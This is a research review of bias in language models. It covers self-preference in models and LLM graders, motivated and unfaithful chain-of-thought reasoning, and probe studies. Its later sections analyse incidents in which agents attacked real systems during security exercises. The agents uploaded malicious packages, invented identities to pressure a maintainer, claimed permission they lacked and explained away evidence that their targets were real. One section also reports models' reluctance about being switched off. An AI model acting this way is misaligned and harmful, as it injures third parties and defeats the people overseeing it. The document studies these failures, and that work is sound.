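This is close to a test of weighing, because the evidence stays the same when the name changes. But the researchers divided each model's scores by how much its answers to the same sentence varied from name to name, so the scores mainly reflect how consistently a model favours certain names. Suppose two models are given only sentences for which "not credible" is correct. The large one gives Sweden a 2 percent chance of being credible and Algeria 1 percent, every time. The small one gives Sweden 40 percent and Algeria 10 percent on half the sentences, and the reverse on the other half. The large model scores +1 for Sweden and −1 for Algeria, while the small one scores zero for both, even though names affect its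 answers far more. Larger models may therefore just be more consistent in which names they favour.

Larger models may weigh evidence fairly even if they have firmer opinions. A model with a strong prior can give a contrary study full weight and still keep its view.

Firm opinions might still make models weigh arguments unfairly. They seem to do this in people, since Stanovich and West could predict people's bias from the strength of their opinions. *IssueBench* (2025) found something comparable when models had to argue an assigned position in writing. The stronger a model's usual stance on an issue, the harder it was to make the model write against it. But larger models in the same family were slightly easier to steer. Scale could therefore strengthen a model's opinions and also make it better at setting them aside on request.

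### Preferring whichever model it is told it is

Models can also favour themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) ran 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model sees a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and writes one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". An impartial model would pair its own name with good words and its rival's with bad words about half the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 87 to 98 percent of the time on their public websites.

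Lehr and colleagues also report effect sizes, the distance from an even split divided by the standard deviation of the answers. An effect size of 0.8 usually counts as large, and those on the websites ranged from 1.1 to 5.2. But a model asked the same thing many times gives nearly the same answer each time, so the standard deviation is small, which makes the effect size large. Claude preferred itself to GPT on 97 percent of the words, with an effect size of 5.2, while GPT-4o preferred itself to Gemini on slightly more of them, 98 percent, with a smaller effect size of 4.3. The percentages are therefore a better guide to how strong the preference is.

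The preference disappeared when the researchers sent the same task to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. On the website, the company's hidden instructions apparently tell the model that it is ChatGPT. The interface adds no such instructions, and without them GPT-4o was so unsure of its identity that it would say it was Claude. This let Lehr and colleagues assign identities in a single line of the prompt:

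| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: prefers GPT to Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: prefers GPT to Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: prefers Gemini to GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: prefers Gemini to Claude | 90% | 12% |

The models even preferred "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist, when the prompt identified them as Kingo, so their preference can't come only from training text about real products.

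Another set of experiments comes closest to a true test of myside bias. The models rated job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. Each description came in two versions, which named different AI models as the one the candidate had praised or the product used. The researchers assigned each model an identity instead of measuring its opinions, and they tested every description under both identities, so any real difference between the two AI models cancels out. When GPT-4o was assigned the ChatGPT identity, it rated the medical chatbot 0.15 points safer if GPT powered it than if Gemini did. When it was assigned the Gemini identity, it rated the Gemini-powered chatbot 0.55 points safer. That swing of 0.7 points was the largest in the twelve comparisons, and most were between 0.2 and 0.4. The assigned identity had a statistically significant effect in eleven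 of the twelve.

Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely helped. On the word task, Gemini's preference didn't change and GPT-4o's fell slightly. In the rating experiments, the models' answers favoured the option on their own side 65.6 percent of the time without the instruction and 64.9 percent with it. This is hard to reconcile with Stanovich's idea that people who know they should set a belief aside can use their ability to do so. However, an instruction to be unbiased doesn't specify which bias to look for. Warning the model that it may favour products built on itself would be a better test of the idea.

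Lehr and colleagues also take this result as evidence that the models weren't merely playing a role, since a model playing an unbiased role should have become fair. That conclusion seems too strong, because the prompt still told the model that it was ChatGPT, and a model could play ChatGPT while believing its praise of ChatGPT was impartial. Either way, the side a model takes can depend on one line of text that it cannot check. The experiments did not compare models of different sizes in one family.

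### Grading its own work

Developers often use models to grade answers, including their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. But a strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that if developers can't distinguish bias from a justified preference, they may trust a biased grader because it is capable.

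Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these explanations by using maths, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Each of eleven models compared its own answer with another model's, without being told which was its own. The more capable models chose their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. In maths, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose that answer 86 percent of the time in maths and 73 percent in general knowledge. Smaller models generally chose their own wrong answers less often.

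A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a control in which the grader compared the same correct answer with another model's wrong answer instead of its own. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B put the probability that its own wrong answer was better than the correct one at 62 percent on average, compared with about 43 percent for another model's wrong answer, so only the 19-point difference can be self-preference.

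On average, this control removed about 90 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, but the amount left varied with model size. The table shows how many points remained for the Qwen2.5 models. A negative number means that the grader was harder on its own wrong answers than on other models'.

| Parameters | Open-ended requests | General knowledge | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
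| 0.5 billion | −0.2 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | −0.4 | – | – | – |
| 3 billion | −2.3 | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| 7 billion | 4.9 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| 14 billion | 9.2 | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| 32 billion | 11.9 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 72 billion | – | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 |

This is the best evidence so far on the prediction that size does little to reduce a model's bias toward itself, and in this case the bias grows with size. The increase is steady for open-ended requests and general knowledge but uneven in maths and programming, where the largest model had only 20 and 45 wrong answers to test, respectively.

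Other families are less consistent. Llama models showed no self-preference in maths at any size. On general knowledge, the excess rose from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to 7.3 points for Llama 3.1 at 70 billion. But it was 23.3 points for the later Llama 3.3, which is the same size, so training can matter as much as size. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested graders that accept images as well as text, found relatively strong self-preference in Gemini 2.5 Pro and some small models, but little in GPT-4o.

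The remaining preference may have causes other than loyalty. A model that wrote a wrong answer probably believed it, which would be a reason to prefer it to a different wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were similar but less precise, so belief in the answer doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Larger models may also write more persuasive mistakes, which any grader would choose more often. A model may also prefer text that it finds easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that the graders found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable texts, self-preference was still clear on programming tasks but almost gone on medical questions.

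Larger models also make fewer mistakes that they could favour. In Roytburg's test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 173 wrong answers to general-knowledge questions and the largest gave 50. Multiplying each model's number of wrong answers by its excess preference estimates how many extra times it would choose its own mistake over a correct answer. This estimate is about 5 for the smallest of the five models tested on these questions and between 9 and 11 for each of the others. From 7 to 72 billion parameters, the growing bias cancelled out nearly all the benefit of making fewer mistakes.

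## Whether longer reasoning corrects a bias or defends it

If a model is biased towards a wrong answer, longer reasoning might correct the mistake. It might also add arguments for that answer, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished reasoning which happened.

Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a bridge design is safe, and the model's first impression is yes. If a long calculation also ends in "yes", the model may have checked its first impression or only defended it. To find out which, a researcher can vary the length of the reasoning and see whether the bias shrinks, or swap in different reasoning and see whether the answer changes. She can also track the model's answer as it reasons. If the model is really checking, it should abandon wrong answers that match its first impression as readily as other wrong answers.

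### More steps, same bias

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management decisions. Each had a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature known to bias people, such as an arbitrary number before an estimate. Kraishan requested reasoning limits between 0 and 8,192 tokens, but these often didn't control how much the models wrote. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest one. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens the models wrote, and found no model whose bias reliably shrank as that number grew.

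The ranges were narrow, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens at the highest limit, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any problem. The measure also counts a shift in either direction as bias. The largest shift was in the loss aversion problems, where the models' answers moved 59 percent of the answer scale in the opposite direction from people's. Kraishan suggests that a model that maximised expected value would do the same, so some of this measured bias may be good reasoning.

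The result is clearest for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull answers toward it. Anchoring shifted the models' answers by 16 percent of the scale, in the same direction as it shifts people's, and longer reasoning did not reduce the shift. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced it by only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

Longer reasoning can make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but right only 85 to 90 percent of the time with long reasoning. Another question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the birthday puzzle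 and tried to apply its solution, and longer reasoning lowered accuracy for Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. But longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so reasoning length and model size don't have the same effect.

The models also predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of .73. Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours when it didn't reason, but with more reasoning it overrode this better first judgment, giving more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A few examples of real students and their grades largely solved the problem.

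In the study's largest drop, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit question with five distracting statements fell from 70 percent in its shortest attempts to 30 percent in its longest. The model chose its own length, though, and a confused model may write more, so the drop doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors. When the researchers requested particular amounts of reasoning, R1's accuracy stayed about the same.

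One set of questions asked about the model itself, including how it felt about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for R1. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about being switched off. With longer reasoning, it often expressed reluctance and doubted whether the reluctance was real. Nobody knows which reply is more accurate, so the change isn't evidence of growing bias.

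### Stopping once the answer is welcome

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user mentioned a bet. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the user and a friend would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5.6.

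In every model tested, the final answer was more biased than the first estimate in the reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million for the good cause to get the money. Its estimates went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, mostly because it kept lowering its guess for the number of spots per giraffe. Meanwhile, it repeatedly wrote that it was giving its honest estimate regardless of the bet.

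Yet in most models, the longer the reasoning, the smaller the bias. That looks like correction, but Betley and colleagues found another explanation. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side. These are the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting:

| First estimate | Final answer on the good side | Final answer on the bad side |
|---|---|---|
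| On the good side | 92% | 8% |
| On the bad side | 48% | 52% |

The model left the bad side six times as often as it left the good side. Many of the longer attempts started on the bad side and never left it, which makes long reasoning look fairer than it is.

This resembles Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's account of the numerate partisan, who checks an answer only when it is unwelcome. But her table of cities had a right answer, and careful checking led her to it. When a model estimates giraffe spots, it can reach almost any total by changing a plausible assumption, so more checking gives it more chances to reach the total its bias favors.

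Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, so extra reasoning seems to help somewhat. The researchers chose the settings, so a bad first estimate can't explain this difference. Perhaps a model that reasons briefly picks a convenient number immediately, while one that reasons at length starts from a fairer number and then drifts.

The bias of Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning fell almost to zero when the model was told that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" had little effect on Opus 4.7, though it reduced the bias of two earlier versions. Like Stanovich's students, the models could set a preference aside but did not always do so.

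### What a probe can predict

If a model settles on its answer before it starts writing, its activations may show signs of this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs in three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favoured option B. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept a different answer, and aligned if it chose the hinted option both times. They trained probes, which are classifiers that read activations, only on cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint.

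This definition does not refer to what the model wants. Some of the switches may be sensible, since a model that is unsure should give an expert's opinion some weight. In those cases, the fault is that the model's reasoning presents the answer as if the hint had played no part. Models switched most often when the researchers inserted the hinted answer as the model's own earlier reply and asked it to explain its reasoning, which is close to asking it to defend a position.

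Mirtaheri and Belkin recorded a model's activations after it read the hinted question but before it wrote anything. They trained a probe on cases whose outcome they knew, then tested it on new questions. Given a random pair of one motivated case and one other case, the probe ranked the motivated one higher 65 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It distinguished motivated cases from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of the reasoning. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

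So the activations contain some information about what the model will do, but that doesn't mean the answer is already settled. The probe may be detecting the model's uncertainty, which would make any hint more likely to change its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use play any causal role. Another of their probes could usually identify which option the hint had favoured, even when the model did not choose that option, so information can be present in the activations without determining the answer.

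To show a causal role, a researcher has to change the activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They studied a model's decision whether to use a software tool, which a probe could sometimes read before the reasoning began. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The model often then wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of resisting it. This is better evidence that an early leaning shapes the reasoning. But many decisions did not change, and the push may have affected the reasoning directly, not only through the decision.

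### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short and asking for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent on three sets of school science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues interpreted as the reasoning becoming less faithful.

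But steps that a model doesn't need aren't necessarily misleading, just as an adult misleads no one by writing out the working for 7 + 5 when she already knows the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that the 2023 measure closely tracked model accuracy. Some of the apparent decline in faithfulness with size may therefore mean only that the questions are easier for larger models.

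Newer tests support this reading. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict their final answers at each point in their reasoning. On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, R1's answer became predictable from its activations and from its text at about the same rate, so R1 seems to have been working the answer out as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the probes and the text was also smaller on the science questions, but it did not disappear.

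The largest version of R1 settled on its answers to the general knowledge questions earliest and the smallest latest, with little difference between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Almost all the responses in which a model wrote that it had changed its mind also showed a large shift in the probes, so most of these reversals were genuine.

Other models also continue reasoning after their answer has stopped changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026), models often moved to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy.

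When another model judges faithfulness, size seems to matter less. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 open reasoning models, with Claude Sonnet as the judge. The number of parameters a model uses at a time accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in faithfulness. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate trend in either direction, but training clearly matters. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56 and 81 percent.

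Settling on an answer early is harmful only if the answer is wrong, so the question for bias is whether reasoning can stop a model from giving a wrong answer that someone wants. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on image questions they had already answered correctly, this time with a user asserting a wrong answer. When a model gave in, it usually did so in both its reasoning and its answer. The length of the reasoning had no consistent relationship with how often models gave in.

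Islam and colleagues then tested three of the models on the questions where each had given in to all five kinds of pressure, which ranged from a flat assertion to a claim of authority. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's claim in place, and asked only for the answer. This corrected 79 percent of the answers on maths problems but only 31 percent on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

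The maths result shows that the answer can depend on the written steps, but the restored reasoning presumably included the right answer, so the model could have copied it. This makes the pathology result more striking, because the models usually agreed with the user even with their own correct reasoning in context.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether models keep an answer after arguing for it. In one condition, the user's claim came with the question. In the other, the model answered first, and then the user made the claim and asked it to reconsider. The table shows how often the models switched to the user's wrong answer.

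| Model | Claim comes with the question | Claim comes after the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 37% | 11% |

If writing out its reasoning mainly committed a model to its answer, every rate in the second column should be lower, but only Grok's fell sharply. The request to reconsider may have offset some of that commitment. Still, these models did not reliably defend what they had written, and abandoning a correct argument this easily is a different problem from defending a wrong answer.

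### When training rewards the conclusion

A developer can also create motivated reasoning by accident, by rewarding a conclusion without checking how the model reached it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* tested this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks. In one, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it rewarded the model for recommending, respectively, a safe option, a risky one, an immediate benefit and a larger delayed one. The researchers then prompted the model with principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

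Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less on all five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated their reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose steadily. In a check of 50 responses, its rating matched a researcher's exactly in 27 cases and was within one point in 46. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so help the fight against racism. Models trained to prefer safe options and models trained to prefer risky ones both wrote such justifications, so the cause was the conflict between training and prompt rather than a particular preference. The justifications also misled some automated reviewers.

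The main version of the prompt made this more likely, because it asked the model which answer it thought was right before it considered the principles. When the researchers told the models directly to follow the principles, they complied more often, but compliance still declined during training on most tasks. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would rationalise more or less. The researchers also didn't replace the reasoning to see whether the answers depended on it.

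More faithful reasoning would not necessarily solve this problem, because a model's reasoning can be an accurate record of a biased process, just as a person can sincerely believe her own excuse. In this experiment, the reward depended on the answer and its format, so a fair argument earned no more than an unfair one that reached the same conclusion.

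## Investigations of models that misjudged whether their surroundings were real

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real computer systems during security exercises that were meant to involve only simulated ones. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving four Claude models, across seven runs that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and an early version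 of Opus 4.6 attacked a third party after failing to abort its task. A separate incident happened in July at the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access. In 10 of its 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

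Anthropic at first treated its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The September assessment attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, or selectively reading evidence in ways that justify the model's own actions, and to recklessness, or a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. A reckless model may judge the evidence fairly and go ahead anyway, so the two faults need different tests.

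### The same evidence, in and out of context

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from its software tools during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 percent. It described the output as part of the simulation 72 percent of the time and did not address whether the output was real 27 percent of the time.

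The two figures are not directly comparable, because the copies answered a question while the original model made spontaneous remarks. But silence explains little of the gap, since leaving out the cases where the original model did not address the question raises its figure only from 1.1 to 1.5 percent. It matters more that the original model had read that it was in a simulation and the copies had not.

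Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the surroundings are simulated, and one output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. If both reason correctly, the model in the exercise should still be 96 percent sure that it is in a simulation, while a copy that starts from even odds should be 80 percent sure that the output is real.

This defence gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Four independent outputs of this kind would bring the odds to 256 to 99 in favour of a real system. The outputs aren't fully independent, because a simulation good enough to produce one realistic output can probably produce more. But the prompt described an exercise without internet access, and Mythos 5 soon had to assume that someone had built a copy of much of the internet. After finding several real web domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet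 environment."

The internal research model provides a fairer comparison. Its target shut down partway through the task, and the model then spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had reached was real. Because it was already considering this question, it left only 7 percent of the evidence without comment. It read 31 percent as signs of a real system, 38 percent as signs of a simulation and 24 percent as ambiguous. A separate copy judged that 66 percent pointed to a real system. The gap therefore shrinks from 78 points to 35 when the model is explicitly considering the question. Some of the remaining gap may come from counting the prior twice. But some evidence makes sense only in context. For example, a copy that doesn't know how far a reply had to travel can't tell that it arrived suspiciously fast.

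The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to explain by a legitimate prior. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this almost 90 percent of the time. By its 250th action the figure was about 15 percent, and when it published the package, about 1,400 actions in, it was near zero. The prompt's description of the exercise had not changed, while signs that the internet was real had accumulated, so a fair reasoner would have become more likely to acknowledge possible real effects.

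The model may have come to believe it was in a simulation partly because of its own remarks about one. When its record of the task grew too long, the model replaced it with a summary, a step called compaction. Acknowledgement rose back to about 40 percent after the second compaction, as expected if the summary had left out some of those remarks, but it had fallen after the first.

In another test, the researchers took cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some possibility of harm and asked it why it was continuing. The question contains no evidence for a simulation, yet the model withdrew its admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when the researchers challenged it. The model's prior can't justify the change, because the 5 percent estimate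 should already have included that prior.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described their question as a private note that operators would not read (27 percent, against 13 percent otherwise). Its answers therefore depended partly on the audience, so they are uncertain evidence of what it believed. Anthropic looked for hidden doubts with a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, the tool's output described them as real. However, the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers this weak evidence.

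The internal research model admitted bias more readily. When the researchers asked about its earlier reasoning, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and full bias in 60 percent of them. But in the published example, the researchers accuse the model of explaining away evidence when they ask the question, and models often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true.

### What it took to stop Mythos 5

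To test whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic restarted runs from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs of a real system to the latest output. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of runs, with or without the added evidence.

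The model's beliefs probably changed less than the rise to 88 percent suggests, since a model can write that something might be real while thinking it very unlikely. The researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, and combined runs from this point and an earlier one. It acknowledged this in 17 percent of runs with the added evidence and 10 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

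The model's behavior changed much more when the latest output included an unambiguous notice that the target was live on the public internet. In those runs, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of them it searched for a simulated way to upload it. Its beliefs about its surroundings therefore did affect its actions, but apparently only when there was almost no room for doubt.

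A careful agent would stop much sooner. If harming strangers is 20 times as bad as failing an exercise, it should stop once the chance that the strangers are real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A model that goes ahead when the chance is much higher is reckless, and weighing the evidence more fairly would not by itself correct that part of the failure.

Reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but not for long. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90 percent of the time. The rate fell to 55 percent after one further turn of the model's own work, 45 percent after two and 40 percent after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's continued activity overrides the instruction. Alternatively, any instruction may lose force as it gets further back in the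 text. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by following the reminder with three turns of unrelated text.

### When the convenient belief is about permission

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89 percent of the time, but it also answered 75 percent of the time that it had permission to access the system. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

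Adding a record of the company's long history hardly affected how often Opus 4.7 engaged with the site (69 percent before, 67 percent after). A banner denying permission reduced this to 23 percent, and most of that engagement was only reading pages. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that it had none. Its doubtful belief differed from that of Mythos 5 but served the same purpose of allowing the task to continue.

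The internal model also seems to have been looking for a way to finish its task. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the real targets but always started looking for simulated ones. But when its instructions offered a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a faulty command kept it in the exercise.

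### Biased reasoning across model generations

To compare its models, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that brought out biased reasoning and ran each model through them five times. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Seven older models, from the Claude 4 series up to Opus 4.8, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. The table compares some of these scores with results from a faulty security exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its limits.

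| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4.5–4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5–4.7 | 39% |
| Mythos Preview | 2.4 | – |
| Mythos 5 | 4.0 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% |

Mythos 5 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so newer models don't always reason more fairly. But the newest models scored best, including Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison. Greater capability evidently doesn't prevent a model from becoming less biased.

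Comparisons between versions of the same model are better evidence about the effects of training. Opus 5's average score fell from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5 scored 5.2 midway through reinforcement learning and 4.1 in its final, released version. Anthropic also trained a version from the same midpoint on a wider range of alignment environments, which are tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. This version scored 2.8, which is 1.3 points below the released model. That difference is nearly as large as the 1.6-point gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

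Anthropic had left early versions of these environments out of the released model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. That training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may have encouraged the model to resolve doubts without asking.

The scores are rough because 60 runs of 12 scenarios provide less information than 60 different scenarios would. Anthropic also chose scenarios that brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models, which could make any model not used in the selection look better than it should.

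The scores also do not predict harmful actions well. Opus 4.7 reasoned at least as badly as Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often. Opus 5 scored far better than Opus 4.7 but took such actions more often. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in the faulty exercise Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5.

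Reinforcement learning could have rewarded Mythos 5 for calling its surroundings simulated, as in the example of the database agent. In a group of computer tasks, Anthropic found that the model sometimes used this claim to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, but the rate fell from 0.65 percent of episodes early in training to 0.14 percent late in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning also fell, from 3.4 to 2.0 percent of episodes. These declines are evidence against the simplest version of the reward explanation, although Anthropic could count only the excuses that the model wrote down.

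Many training environments are simulated, which could give a model another reason to make the mistake. It may learn to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, because in training that assumption would usually be right.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed the UK incident from the summary that Mythos 5 would have worked from after a compaction. They removed wording that wrongly suggested the maintainer was simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued its task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns in a fully simulated environment. In separate conversations, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

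With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run, counting preparation of a harmful action as continuing. When the summary also had a section with instructions not to attack, the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic's notice had blocked the original route more effectively, perhaps because it was in the latest output and only a few turns followed it.

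These runs make it hard to defend Mythos 5 on the grounds that it had a legitimate prior. It could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but it didn't act on that conclusion while working. This resembles Stanovich's account of people who can set a belief aside but don't notice that they need to. In the runs where models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. Many of the attacks therefore involved no visible reasoning about harm, biased or unbiased.

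The mismatch seen in Mythos 5 also appears in other models, including OpenAI's. Of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, six (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

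Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 pointed out in 83 percent of its answers that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, which many real programmers use. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. It sometimes treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of an elaborate simulation.

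Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All 15 invalid reasons also supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of motivated reasoning. But the maintainer was real, so a model arguing otherwise would have to rely on bad reasons whatever its motive. A better test would keep the evidence the same but change the task so that the model could complete it only if the maintainer were real. If the model then found the same profile convincing evidence of a real person, its conclusion would clearly depend on the task.

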